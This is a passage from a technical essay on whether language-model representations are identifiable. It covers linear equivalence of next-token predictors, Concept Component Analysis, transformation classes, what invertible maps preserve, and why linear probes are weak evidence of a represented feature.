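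A has no inverse even when it is square. Each row of D is the difference between two probability distributions, so its entries sum to zero, and adding the same number to every log-probability doesn't change f(x). This is harmless by itself, because probabilities must sum to one, which fixes the number. But *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) attributes to the 2025 paper a version of the theorem that requires a square matrix of such differences, with as many rows as there are states, to be invertible. No set of probabilities can meet that requirement.

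### Unmixing with a sparsity assumption

*Concept Component Analysis* aims to recover each hidden variable separately, but the 2025 formula concerns joint states, such as "royal and male". The probability of "royal" is the sum of the probabilities of "royal and male" and "royal and female", and in general no linear operation on their logarithms can compute this sum. Liu and colleagues therefore propose a new formula in which f(x) is approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of each variable's values. For 27 yes-or-no variables, the mixing matrix has 54 columns instead of about 134 million.

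This requires the stronger condition that the context alone almost determines every hidden variable. When it does, the probability of a joint state is close to the product of the individual probabilities, and its logarithm is close to the sum of their logarithms. But many contexts don't meet this condition. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" does not determine whether the next word is "king" or "queen". The proof also has a problem, because it uses a lemma to remove the remainder, but the quantity that the lemma sends to zero is the term that contains the hidden variables. Taken at face value, the argument again gives every context the same vector.

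The formula can still hold in particular cases, as it does in the toy model. The model's first coordinate is half the log-odds of royal over common, and its second is half the log-odds of male over female. In the sheared copy, the first coordinate is the sum of these two coordinates. Unmixing means finding the original coordinates from the copy alone. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this problem is ill-posed, since many different decompositions produce the same vectors.

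To choose among them, they assume sparsity, meaning that only a few hidden variables are active in any context. Sparse autoencoders, which are popular in interpretability research, rest on a similar assumption. These networks learn a large set of features and rebuild each of a model's vectors from a small number of them. Concept Component Analysis also learns to rebuild the vectors, but it treats its features as log-probabilities. A log-probability of zero means certainty, so the method first uses an approximate exponential to turn the features back into something like probabilities, then applies the sparsity penalty.

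Liu and colleagues add sparsity to the theorem, which does not imply it. They cite results from sparse dictionary learning in which sparsity singles out one decomposition under certain conditions, but they concede that in practice several sparse solutions may fit equally well and that some may capture noise. The theory calls for linear unmixing, but their best variant also rescales the features of each context by their own spread, which is a nonlinear operation.

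The researchers compared Concept Component Analysis with three kinds of sparse autoencoder on five models from the Pythia, Gemma and Qwen families. Each method learned 32,768 features from 200 million tokens. For each of the same 27 contrasts, the researchers matched one feature to the output of a trained linear classifier and measured the correlation between the two. The average correlation was roughly 0.70 to 0.80 for the best variant of Concept Component Analysis and 0.60 to 0.70 for the sparse autoencoders.

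The advantage may be smaller than this suggests. In 2025, Liu and colleagues reported averages of 0.742 and 0.762 for one of the same autoencoder types on two of the same Pythia models, with what appears to be the same test. Also, when there are few words, high correlations are easy to find by searching thousands of features. The new autoencoder that Liu and colleagues proposed had its highest correlation, between 0.97 and 0.995, on the contrast with only four word pairs ("he" and "his"). On 113 classification tasks with few training examples, Concept Component Analysis often did better than the autoencoders, but the differences were not statistically significant. It did better on nearly all of the eight tasks whose test data differed from the training data.

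The classifiers used as the standard are trained on the model's vectors, so a high correlation shows that two methods of interpreting the same vectors agree. Neither method has been checked against the hidden causes of the text, so none of these comparisons measures structural identifiability.

### Theorems without hidden variables

Marconato and colleagues avoid these difficulties by not assuming any hidden variables. Their result about the query "Is the text written in English?" does not require a variable for the text's language.

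Liu and colleagues object that such results relate trained models only to each other, not to the true causes of text. That is correct, but it also means that the results don't depend on Liu and colleagues' assumptions about how text arises. A linear probe for English can exist in every equivalent model whether or not a discrete "language" variable helped to generate the text. Anyone who claims that the probe detects such a variable has to defend the generative model separately, because equal predictions do not establish it.

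## Transformation classes from arbitrary relabelling to exact recovery

Concept Component Analysis needed a sparsity assumption because the theorem behind it leaves a whole matrix undetermined. Other assumptions leave different sets of possible maps, ranging from nearly every invertible map to the identity alone. The set determines what someone can infer about the hidden variables from a representation.

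### Indeterminacy sets

Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2023), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, define all such sets in the same way. In their setting, hidden variables u follow a distribution P, and a generator γ turns them into an observation x = γ(u). To fit the model, a researcher picks P from a set of allowed distributions and γ from a set of allowed generators. Different hidden values must produce different observations. Suppose that two fits, (γ, P) and (γ′, P′), give the same distribution of observations. The map

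h(u) = γ′⁻¹(γ(u))

then translates one fit into the other. It turns a hidden value into an observation with the first generator, then finds the hidden value from which the second generator would produce the same observation. The model's *indeterminacy set* contains every map that arises in this way.

Their main theorem states that h belongs to this set exactly when it has the form γ′⁻¹∘γ for two allowed generators and also carries one allowed distribution to another. The first requirement gives γ′(h(u)) = γ(u), so if h also carries P to P′, the two fits produce the same observations. The same reasoning proves the converse. Assumptions about generators limit which maps meet the first requirement, and assumptions about distributions limit which meet the second. An identifiability theorem shows that the maps meeting both lie in some simple transformation class, such as the linear maps.

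Text fits this setting badly because, as Xi and Bloem-Reddy point out, continuous hidden variables cannot correspond one to one with discrete observations. Most models of discrete data therefore fall outside their theory. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) extends the theorem to some generators that involve chance, and *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) extends it to models whose hidden variables depend on an observed attribute. An example from Squires and Ravikumar, adapted here to words, shows why chance makes recovery harder. Suppose two models each produce "hot" half the time and "cold" half the time. In the first, one cause has probability 3/4 and produces "hot" two thirds of the time and "cold" otherwise, while a second cause always produces "cold". In the second model, each word has its own cause. When the word is "cold", the two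 causes in the first model are equally likely, but in the second model only one cause is possible. To exclude such cases, their theorem requires all allowed generators to share the same source of noise.

### Nine classes and two hidden variables

Suppose every text describes an object with a size s and a warmth w, each on a scale where 0 is neutral. The hidden variables are u = (s, w) and the representation is z = (z₁, z₂). A reader of the representation knows that the hidden variables are size and warmth, but not how the coordinates relate to them. In the table, M is an invertible matrix, Q is an orthogonal matrix, Π is a matrix that reorders coordinates, and Λ is a diagonal matrix that multiplies each coordinate by a nonzero number. The functions ψ are invertible, and π reorders the variables or the blocks. The row on blocks adds the object's price because it needs a third variable.

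| Class | Formula | What the reader can still say | Assumptions that lead to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | z = h(u), h invertible | These two objects have the same size and the same warmth. | Independent variables, any generator |
| Affine | z = Mu + a | The third object is halfway between the first two in both respects. | Gaussian mixture, piecewise affine generator |
| Linear | z = Mu | This object is neutral in both respects. | Next-token predictors without biases (between models only) |
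| Orthogonal | z = Qu | The first object is more like the second than the third, counting size and warmth equally. | Standard Gaussian variables, linear generator |
| Blockwise | z_B = ψ_B(u_π(B)) for each block B | These coordinates depend on size and warmth but not on price. | Pairs of texts that differ in one block only |
| Componentwise up to permutation | z_j = ψ_j(u_π(j)) | These objects match in one variable and differ in the other. | A known label that shifts the variables' distributions |
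| Permutation with scaling | z = ΠΛu | In one variable, the first gap is twice the second. | Independent variables, at most one Gaussian, linear generator |
| Signed permutation | z = ΠΛu, entries of Λ are ±1 | These objects differ by one unit in one variable and two in the other. | The same, with every variance set to 1 |
| Identity | z = u | This object has size 2 and warmth −1. | Fixed distributions, triangular generator |

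In *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the blockwise and componentwise formulas and describe the blockwise guarantee as weaker but often more realistic.

### The classes do not form a single ladder

The classes in the table are not fully nested, since neither the linear class nor the componentwise class contains the other. The shear (s, w) → (s + w, w) is linear but not componentwise, because its first coordinate mixes size with warmth, while the map (s, w) → (s³, w) is componentwise but not linear.

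Linear maps overlap with maps that permute the hidden variables and transform each one separately, and the overlap is permutation with scaling. If z₁ depends on only one hidden variable and is also a linear function of the hidden variables, it must be a constant multiple of that variable. If affine maps replace linear ones, the overlap also allows a shift. Orthogonal maps and permutations with scaling also overlap, with neither class containing the other. Their overlap is the signed permutations, which excludes a rotation by 45 degrees (only orthogonal) and a doubling of size (only a permutation with scaling).

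The class of arbitrary maps can be narrowed in two ways. One goes through affine, linear and orthogonal maps, and the other through blockwise maps, componentwise maps and permutations with scaling. Both lead to the signed permutations. The classes in the second sequence are not fully nested, since a permutation that swaps warmth with price would break up the block of size and warmth.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) rank the classes by strength and match tasks with the class each requires: affine for classification with two categories, blockwise for steering a model's behaviour, and elementwise for editing its knowledge. They say the elementwise guarantee is the strongest and subsumes the others. This is true if "elementwise" means permutation with scaling, but not if it allows nonlinear functions.

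Suppose three objects have size and warmth (s, w) equal to (0, 0), (1, −¼) and (2, −2). Only the second has a positive sum s + w, and a straight line separates it from the other two. If the representation cubes the size, the objects move to (0, 0), (1, −¼) and (8, −2). These points lie on one line with the second in between, so no linear classifier can separate it from the others. A componentwise representation can therefore fail at the task with the weakest requirements on their list.

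### What the assumptions remove

Nonlinear independent component analysis starts with the arbitrary class. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen (1999) and Francesco Locatello and colleagues (2019) proved that independence alone is not enough to recover hidden variables from unlabelled data. Joshi and colleagues base much of their argument on this result.

To see why, suppose size and warmth are independent, each with a standard Gaussian distribution. We can swirl the plane by rotating every point (s, w) about the origin by an angle, in radians, equal to its distance from the origin. Each circle around the origin turns as a whole, and the Gaussian density is constant on each circle, so the distribution stays the same. The new coordinates are still independent and Gaussian, but each now depends on both size and warmth. If the original variables are continuous but not Gaussian, we can first stretch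 each into a Gaussian, then swirl, and then undo the stretching. A generator that first reverses this transformation produces exactly the same data from the new variables. Without a restriction on the generator or on the hidden distribution, even the number of clusters among the hidden values is undetermined, according to *End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (2026).

*Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) reaches the affine class without labels by restricting both the hidden variables and the generator. The hidden variables follow a mixture of Gaussians, and the generator is affine on each of finitely many regions, as in a network built from rectified linear units. Three further conditions exclude coincidences, the main one being that no affine map other than the identity maps the mixture onto itself, as a half turn would if the mixture were symmetric. If the coordinates are also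 independent within each Gaussian, the remaining ambiguity reduces to permuting, scaling and shifting the coordinates.

The orthogonal class is familiar from factor analysis, a statistical method that combines a linear generator with standard Gaussian variables u. A matrix M preserves the distribution of u only if the covariance of Mu, which is MMᵀ, equals the identity matrix, so M must be orthogonal. Roland Zimmermann and colleagues reached the same class in 2021 for contrastive learning, in which a network learns to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same input. Their theorem assumes that the alterations change the hidden variables equally in all directions. Nelson and colleagues object that nobody can check this assumption without access to those variables.

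Nelson and colleagues prove an approximate result for earlier layers. If two models have the same outputs, and their later layers change small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, then an orthogonal map and a shift align the earlier representations. The remaining error is at most c·√(2L + L²) times the width of the representation space. The constant c grows with the number of dimensions. In three dimensions it is about 18.8, so the bound exceeds the width of the space unless L is below about 0.0014. For a language model with hundreds of dimensions, the bound guarantees very little.

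Theorems that separate the variables usually need information beyond the observations. In the 2020 theorem of Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues, each observation comes with a known label, such as the source of a text. Size and warmth must be independent among texts with the same label, and their distributions must differ enough from label to label. Xi and Bloem-Reddy explain that the map h must then carry an allowed distribution to an allowed distribution for every label at once, so each new label rules out more maps. The swirl, for example, preserves a Gaussian centred on the origin but deforms the distribution of a source that describes mostly large objects. With smoothness conditions on the generator, only componentwise maps and permutations remain. For Gaussian variables, this result requires more than twice as many labels as variables, by Wu's count, so size and warmth would need at least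 five.

*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) proves a blockwise result as a step toward a componentwise one. Its proof shows that the recovered variables in each block do not change when the true variables in the other block do.

Paired texts are another source of information. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of samples that differ in an unknown set of variables. The method identifies the variables up to permutation and scaling, but it cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the pairs.

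Triangular generators show how an assumption about the generator combines with one about the distribution of the variables. Suppose the first of two observed numbers increases with size s and doesn't depend on warmth w, while the second depends on both and increases with w. The map between two such fits has the same form, (s, w) → (h₁(s), h₂(s, w)). If the variables are independent in both fits, then for every value of s, h₂ must carry the distribution of w to the same target distribution. Only one increasing function can do that, so h₂ doesn't depend on s and the map is componentwise. Xi and Bloem-Reddy prove this for any number of variables. If the researcher also fixes the distributions in advance, each function must carry a distribution to itself, so it must be the identity.

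This "exact recovery", at the bottom of the table, guarantees that two researchers who make the same choices get the same numbers. Those numbers are the true sizes and warmths only if the real generator is triangular and the fixed distributions are the real ones. Listing the two observations in the opposite order would generally give different hidden variables, which would also be uniquely determined.

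### Whitening and independent component analysis

For next-token predictors without biases, the starting point is the linear class. Nelson and colleagues reduce it to signed permutations in two steps, applied to each model's vectors separately. (Both steps assume vectors with mean zero, which one can arrange by subtracting the average.)

The first step, whitening, multiplies the vectors by a matrix that makes their coordinates uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. If the two models' vectors were linearly related, the whitened vectors are too, so ẑ′ = Uẑ for some matrix U. The covariance of ẑ is the identity matrix, so the covariance of ẑ′ is UUᵀ. This must also be the identity, because ẑ′ is white, so U is orthogonal. Whitening cannot narrow down U any further, because any rotation of white data is still white.

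The second step, independent component analysis (ICA), chooses among the rotations. Let size and warmth be independent and equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. A coordinate at an angle θ to the size axis is s·cos θ + w·sin θ. Its variance is 1 at every angle, but the average of its fourth power is

1 + sin²(2θ).

This average is 1 when the coordinate is pure size or pure warmth and rises to 2 halfway between them. Minimising it finds the two axes but doesn't determine their order or sign, because it has the same value for size, minus size, warmth and minus warmth. If both variables were Gaussian, the average would be 3 at every angle, so minimising it could not identify the axes.

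The second step therefore relies on the assumption that at most one of the independent variables is Gaussian. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that, for linear mixtures without noise, this assumption is enough to determine the variables up to permutation and scaling. Whitening then fixes the scale by convention.

Nelson and colleagues' own theorem about agreement between models assumes that the quantity ICA optimises has only one best solution, apart from reordering and changes of sign. It does not assume that the hidden variables are independent, so two models can meet the condition and agree on their axes even if the axes match no hidden variable. For example, if large objects in the texts tend to be cold, size and warmth are correlated. Whitening followed by a rotation always gives uncorrelated coordinates, so those coordinates cannot be size and warmth.

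In practice the second step is also imperfect. For the two copies of Pythia-160M, the best reordering of coordinates left an average error of 0.219. Nelson and colleagues reduced this to 0.202 with ICA, about a quarter of the reduction that the best rotation gives. For a pair of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in missing parts of their inputs, ICA achieved nearly 60% of the best rotation's reduction.

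### Metrics that misjudge the class

Researchers usually test a method on artificial data with known hidden variables to see which class it has reached. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested the metrics used for this. They built representations directly from the hidden variables instead of training models, so any misleading score came from the metric.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each hidden variable with one coordinate of the representation and averages the correlations. A score of 1 is supposed to indicate permutation with scaling, but mixtures of the hidden variables also score highly when those variables are correlated. For example, suppose size s and warmth w have equal variances and the representation is z = (2s + w, s + 2w). The MCC is 0.89 if s and w are uncorrelated and 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9, although the mixing is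 the same in both cases. Joshi and colleagues prove that the score of a mixed representation approaches 1 as the correlation does. This holds for typical mixtures, but the score of (s + w, s − w) falls towards 0.5.

The MCC also gave a perfect score to a representation that kept only one of ten hidden variables, because it counts only the pairs it can make. It gave 0.83 to pure noise when there were half as many coordinates as samples. Joshi and colleagues warn that studies of large language models often have even fewer samples per coordinate. However, by their own formula, the score of noise grows with √(2 log m / n), where m is the number of coordinates and n the number of samples. For 4,096 coordinates and 500 samples, this is about 0.18, which is still misleading but much less so than 0.83.

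Another common score, R², measures how well a linear regression predicts the hidden variables from the representation. It stayed near zero for noise, and correlated variables did not inflate it. But it is 1 for every invertible affine mixture, so it cannot distinguish the affine class from permutation with scaling. A third score, DCI disentanglement, trains a predictor for each hidden variable and checks whether each coordinate helps predict only one of them. It was close to zero for most mixed representations, even when they preserved all the information, but it rose to about 0.8 for a mixed representation with ten times as many coordinates as variables. A high score on one metric is therefore weak evidence that a method recovers the variables up to a particular class of transformations.

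### Order and sign

If a method recovers the variables up to a signed permutation, eight readings of size and warmth remain, since either variable may come first and each may have its sign reversed. For ten variables, there are about 3.7 billion. Nelson and colleagues regard this freedom as generally impossible to remove, because there is no reasonable way to decide which variable comes first or whether, say, a horizontal position should increase to the left or to the right.

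The freedom that an identifiability theorem leaves affects experiments as well as descriptions. Xi and Bloem-Reddy consider two laboratories with equivalent models. Both take the same observation, add the same amount to the same coordinate and generate the result, but one could get a larger object and the other a colder one. Xi and Bloem-Reddy show that the results agree for every observation, coordinate and amount only if the map between the two models is a pure shift. The identity is the only signed permutation that is a pure shift.

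Extra knowledge about the variables can settle order and sign. If we knew that size has a long tail of large values and that warmth is skewed towards cold by a different amount, we could use these distributions to tell the coordinates apart and orient them. But we would already need to know which distribution belongs to size. Someone who swapped the two would fit the data equally well and label every large object as cold.

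## What linear and affine maps preserve

Next-token predictors allow much more freedom than changes of order and sign. The context vectors of two models with the same predictions can differ by any invertible matrix, and also by a shift if the tokens have biases. A claim about a representation is therefore meaningful only if every map in the transformation class leaves its truth value unchanged. Otherwise, the claim could be true of one model and false of another that makes the same predictions.

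"Meaningful" is a technical term here. As Falmagne and Narens (1983) note, measurement theorists often use "meaningfulness" for a form of invariance. The statement that the first coordinate of f(x) is 2 makes sense, but it isn't meaningful in this technical sense because its truth depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

### Klein's geometries and Stevens's scales

The criterion comes from *A comparative review of recent researches in geometry* (Klein, 1872), which Klein wrote to bring order to a field that had split into nearly separate theories. This work, known as the Erlangen programme, defines each geometry by a group of transformations, a set of maps that contains the inverse of every member and the combination of any two. The geometry consists of the properties of figures that every map in the group preserves. In school geometry, the group contains motions, reflections and changes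 of scale, so a triangle's angles are geometric properties but its position and size are not.

A larger group of maps preserves fewer properties. Affine maps preserve the midpoint of a side, but they can turn any triangle into any other, so affine geometry cannot distinguish equilateral triangles from the rest. Klein considered the choice of group arbitrary, but for next-token predictors the group is the set of maps that leave the predictions unchanged, which the linear theorem determines.

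The comparison that Marconato and colleagues draw with covariance in physics also goes back to Klein's Erlangen programme. *Klein vs Mehrtens* (2018) quotes the mathematician Richard Courant as saying that Klein helped to clarify the mathematics of relativity by applying the programme's ideas fifty years after he introduced them.

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, applied similar reasoning to psychology, after a British committee had debated for seven years whether anyone could measure sensations such as loudness. Stevens classified scales by the changes of number that they tolerate:

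- A nominal scale, such as the numbers on football shirts, tolerates any one-to-one substitution.
- An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, tolerates any change that keeps the order.
- An interval scale, such as Celsius, tolerates x′ = ax + b.
- A ratio scale, such as length, tolerates only x′ = ax.

A statistic is appropriate to a scale if it is invariant under the changes the scale allows. Any change that preserves order keeps the same item at the median, but only a change of the form ax + b is guaranteed to keep the same item at the mean.

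Celsius and Fahrenheit readings are related by a change of the form y = ax + b. The ratio of two readings therefore depends on the scale, but the ratio of two differences between readings is the same on both scales, because subtraction removes b and division removes a. An affine map of context vectors has the same form in d dimensions, with a matrix in place of a and a vector in place of b.

Psychologists often break the rule by averaging ordinal data, and Stevens accepted this because it gives useful results. Interpretability researchers can defend some of their measurements in the same way if trained models turn out to share more geometry than their predictions require. Showing that they do requires separate evidence about training.

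### What every equivalent model shares

Suppose an invertible matrix M, followed by a shift a in the affine case, maps one model's context vectors to another's. This map preserves the following properties.

- **Linear dependence and dimension.** If 2u − 3v + w = 0, then 2Mu − 3Mv + Mw = M(2u − 3v + w) = 0. The converse also holds, because M sends only zero to zero. A set of vectors therefore contains the same number of independent vectors in both models and spans a space of the same dimension. With a shift, such an equation is only sure to survive if its weights add up to zero, as 2, −3 and 1 do, because the shifts then cancel.
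- **Parallelism.** If p − q = β(r − s), then M(p − q) = βM(r − s). Any shift cancels within each difference.
- **Ratios along a line.** The point a fraction t of the way from p to q is (1 − t)p + tq, and its image is the same fraction of the way between the images. In the toy model, the contexts (2,1) and (−1,2) have the midpoint (0.5,1.5). The shear takes them to (3,1) and (1,2), and takes their midpoint to (2,1.5), which is again halfway.
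- **Inclusion and intersection of subspaces.** If S lies inside T, the image of S lies inside the image of T. A vector in the images of both S and T comes from only one original vector, because M never merges two points, and that vector must lie in both S and T. So the image of the intersection is the intersection of the images. In the affine case, the same argument applies to lines and planes that miss the origin.
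- **Linear separability.** Suppose a probe labels contexts by whether w·f(x) exceeds a threshold t. Give the other model the weights w′ = M⁻ᵀw and the threshold t′ = t + w′·a. Since w′·(Mf(x) + a) = w·f(x) + w′·a, the new probe gives every context the same label as the old one.
- **Pairings of contexts with token differences.** M acts on the contexts and M⁻ᵀ on the token differences, so f(x)·(g(y) − g(y′)) stays the same. In a model without biases, this number is the log-odds log [p(y | x)/p(y′ | x)]. For f = (2,1), the pairing with "king" minus "queen" is 2, so "king" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as "queen".

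Biases complicate the last item. Shifting the context vectors can change their pairing with the token vectors, and the compensating biases then restore the log-odds but not the pairing. The pairing of a difference between two context vectors with a difference between two token vectors stays the same, and it equals the change in the log-odds between those tokens from one context to the other.

Under the diversity condition, the log-odds determine all the vectors up to the permitted maps. They therefore also determine all the other invariants on the list, even those defined using only context vectors.

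Because separability is invariant, a probe that separates the classes in one model has a counterpart in any equivalent model, but training may not find it. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that gradient descent is sensitive to linear changes of its inputs. Even in linear models, it converges first along the directions in which the inputs vary most, and M can change which directions those are. Two researchers who stop training their probes early could therefore report different accuracies for equivalent models.

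### What the maps destroy

Invertible linear maps need not preserve lengths, angles, axes or sparsity. For any two lists of d independent vectors, some invertible matrix maps one list to the other. Such a map can therefore give a single nonzero vector any positive length and any direction, and two independent vectors any angle strictly between 0 and 180 degrees.

In the toy model, "king" minus "queen" is (0,2) and "king" minus "man" is (2,0), so the two differences are equally long and perpendicular. In the sheared copy they are (0,2) and (2,−2), so the second is about 41% longer than the first and the angle between them is 135 degrees. In general, linear and affine maps preserve ratios of lengths only between parallel vectors.

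Sparsity depends on the axes, and M can map the axes to any d linearly independent directions. The vector for "king" has two nonzero coordinates in the original, (1,1), but one in the copy, (1,0). In general, the same nonzero vector can be (1,0,…,0) in one model and (1,1,…,1) in another. Findings about individual neurons and sparse features therefore require a reason to prefer one basis, just as findings about cosine similarity require a reason to prefer one metric.

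A shift also does not preserve the origin or linear dependence. The vectors (1,1) and (2,2) are linearly dependent, but adding (1,0) to both gives (2,1) and (3,2), which are independent. In a model with biases, a shift can move any context's representation to the origin, so we can't infer anything about a context from a small f(x).

Perpendicularity is preserved in one case, between a difference of two contexts and a difference of two tokens. When these are perpendicular, moving from one context to the other leaves the log-odds of those tokens unchanged, and this is true in every equivalent model. Perpendicularity between two context differences has no such interpretation.

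### Properties that move with the map

Some objects exist in every equivalent model but have different coordinates in each. Mathematicians call them equivariant, as opposed to invariant. In the toy model, moving a context along (0,1) changes the odds of male against female words but not the odds of royal against common words. The shear takes this direction to (1,1), which has the same effect in the copy. The claim that some direction changes only the gender odds is therefore invariant, while the claim that this direction is the second axis fails in the copy.

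A context direction that is parallel to a token direction also may not stay parallel to it in the copy, because M acts on context directions and M⁻ᵀ on token directions. In the original, the context direction (0,1) is parallel to the token difference "king" minus "queen", which is (0,2). This might suggest that the model has a single gender direction for contexts and tokens. In the copy, the token difference is still (0,2), but the context direction is (1,1).

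Klein stated the general principle that a map carrying one space onto another also carries over its group of transformations, and every property of a figure in the first space corresponds to a property of its image in the second. The theorem on relational linearity from Marconato and colleagues follows this principle. Given the subspace Γ that one model uses for the answers to a query, it provides a formula for the corresponding subspace in an equivalent model, without claiming that the two subspaces are the same.

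Anyone who transfers a finding between models must therefore transform it. A vector v that steers one model when added to its context representations becomes Mv in the other, while a probe's weights w become M⁻ᵀw. The cosine similarity between untransformed vectors from two models isn't evidence of whether the vectors encode the same thing.

*Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* gives a theory of which features linear probes can read most easily. In the simplest case, where the relevant directions are orthogonal, the theory ranks individual directions by how common they are in the data and how useful they are for prediction. In the general case, it identifies a whitened subspace that does not depend on the basis. A researcher could then claim that the subspace exists, but not that one particular vector in it is the feature.

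### How many numbers survive

The list of invariants is long, but it may contain little information about a small set of contexts. N context vectors in d dimensions consist of Nd numbers. If the vectors are generic, meaning that they satisfy no special equations, any d of them are independent, and exactly one matrix turns the first d into (1,0,…,0), (0,1,0,…,0) and so on. Applying this matrix uses up all the freedom. The other N − d vectors then have d coordinates each, which makes

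(N − d)d = Nd − d²

numbers that are the same in every equivalent model. They are the weights needed to express each remaining vector as a sum of the first d. A shift removes d more numbers, because it can move one vector to the origin first.

If N is at most d, linear maps preserve nothing about N independent context vectors except their independence, since a linear map can turn them into any other N independent vectors. The smallest GPT-2 model has 768 dimensions, so this applies to the context vectors of 768 generic sentences, taken alone. With 2,000 sentences, linear maps preserve 946,176 of the 1,536,000 degrees of freedom, or about 62%.

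Kornblith and colleagues proved a version of this for measures of similarity between networks. Any measure that is invariant to invertible linear maps gives the same score to all representations with at least as many dimensions as data points, if the data points' vectors are linearly independent. Suppose the N vectors of one representation are the rows of a matrix X, and those of another are the rows of Y. We can add rows to each until both are square and invertible, giving X̂ and Ŷ. Then A = X̂⁻¹Ŷ is invertible and XA = Y, so replacing X with Y does not change the score.

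Canonical correlation analysis, the second step of the SVCCA comparison of GPT-2 models, gives the same result after any invertible linear map of either representation. It also finds correlation between unrelated representations, even when the number of points N exceeds the dimension d. For two unrelated random representations, the average squared correlation is about d/N, which is 0.38 for 768 dimensions and 2,000 points.

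Kornblith and colleagues concluded that a similarity measure should ignore only orthogonal maps and changes of overall scale. They observed that networks trained from different random starting weights tend to have similar directions of greatest variation, which a measure that ignores all linear maps cannot detect. This is a good reason to use the kind of measure they recommend when studying training, but a network's predictions still do not determine those directions.

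Real context vectors are not generic. If 500 of them lay exactly in a three-dimensional subspace, this would be invariant even in a model with 768 dimensions. In practice, vectors usually lie only near a subspace, and nearness is not invariant, because M can stretch the small components outside the subspace until they are as large as the rest, as whitening does.

Much of the lost content can be recovered by comparing contexts with tokens. Klein observed that a property of a figure that is lost under a larger group can be recovered as a relation between the figure and an additional, fixed figure. Here the additional figure is a set of d independent token differences. Only the identity matrix leaves them all unchanged, so a context's pairings with them act as coordinates that every equivalent model shares. For example, the context (2,1) has no invariant length or direction by itself, but its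 pairings with "king" minus "queen" and "king" minus "man" are 2 and 4 in the original model and in every copy. In general, if N and K are both at least d, N contexts and K token differences have (N + K)d − d² invariant numbers, which are the numbers needed to specify their table of log-odds.

### Why a successful probe is weak evidence

Linear separability is an invariant, and researchers often treat it as evidence that a model represents a feature, but it is guaranteed for small sets of contexts. If d + 1 points in d-dimensional space are in general position, meaning that no plane of fewer than d dimensions contains them all, a linear probe can fit any labelling of them with 1 and −1. Fitting the labels means finding weights w and a constant c such that w·z + c equals the label of every point z. This gives d + 1 linear equations in d + 1 unknowns, which have a solution because the points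 are in general position. With 768 dimensions, a linear probe can therefore fit even random labels on 769 such contexts.

Thomas Cover's counting theorem, published in 1965, covers larger sets. Let C(N, d) be the number of ways in which a hyperplane through the origin can divide N points in d dimensions into two labelled groups, when any d of the points are independent. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. Add one new point. Each separable labelling of the old points extends to the new one in at least one way. It extends in two ways if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point removes one dimension, so C(N, d − 1) labellings have this property. Hence

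C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1),

and repeated use of this equation gives

C(N, d) = 2 Σ (N − 1 choose i), where the sum runs from i = 0 to d − 1.

Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, trace the result to Ludwig Schläfli in the nineteenth century, and its two- and three-dimensional cases to Jakob Steiner in 1826.

Most probes have a threshold, which is equivalent to appending a 1 to every vector, so they can produce C(N, d + 1) labellings. For four points in a plane, this is 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The toy model's token vectors form a square, and the two labellings a probe cannot produce put "king" and "woman" on one side and "queen" and "man" on the other. No probe can separate those pairs in a linear copy of the model either.

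Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, put the capacity of a linear classifier at two points per adjustable weight, the size at which half of all labellings are separable. A linear probe on 768 dimensions with a threshold has 769 adjustable weights, so its capacity is 1,538 contexts. By Cover's formula, the probe can fit about 99.99% of labellings of 1,400 contexts but only about 0.004% of labellings of 1,700.

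A perfect fit to several thousand contexts is therefore unlikely to be an accident, but it may not determine how the probe should label a new context. Cover called a new point ambiguous if some hyperplanes that fit the training labels put it on one side and others put it on the other. If the training labels are chosen at random from the separable labellings, and there are three times as many training points as weights, about half of new points are ambiguous. So accuracy on new contexts is much better evidence than a perfect fit to the training contexts.

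But even good accuracy on new contexts does not single out a meaning. For 2,000 contexts and 768 dimensions, fewer than one in 10²⁴ labellings are separable, but that leaves more than 10⁵⁷⁰, and people have names for very few of them. Philosophers have similarly objected that purely structural descriptions of the world are trivial. Many separable labellings will also agree on almost every context with the one a researcher has in mind, so a probe for "royal" may equally be a probe for something that usually accompanies royalty.

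The pairings explain what such a probe measures at the final layer. Under the diversity condition, the weight vector of any linear probe is a linear combination of token differences. In a model without biases, the probe's output, apart from its threshold, is the same combination of next-token log-odds. In the toy model, a probe that reads the first coordinate computes half the log-odds of "king" over "man". In a model with hundreds of dimensions, the combination may involve hundreds of tokens, many with no obvious connection to the label.

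## Claims about neurons, axes and sparse features

A linear probe can combine all the coordinates of a representation, so it has a counterpart in every equivalent model. Many interpretability findings concern something more specific, such as one neuron that responds to legal citations, one axis that encodes gender, or one learned feature for adverbs of frequency. At the final layer, these findings may not hold in other models with the same predictions, because the linear maps between their representations need not preserve axes. At earlier layers, how representations can change without affecting predictions depends on the network's architecture.

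### Rotations that a transformer can absorb

A transformer keeps a vector for each position in the text and passes it from layer to layer. This vector is the *residual stream*. Each layer reads it through a matrix, computes something, and adds the result back through another matrix. Let h be the vector, W_in the matrix that reads it, a the result of the computation and W_out the matrix that writes the result back. For any rotation R, replace

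h with Rh, W_in with W_in Rᵀ, and W_out with R W_out.

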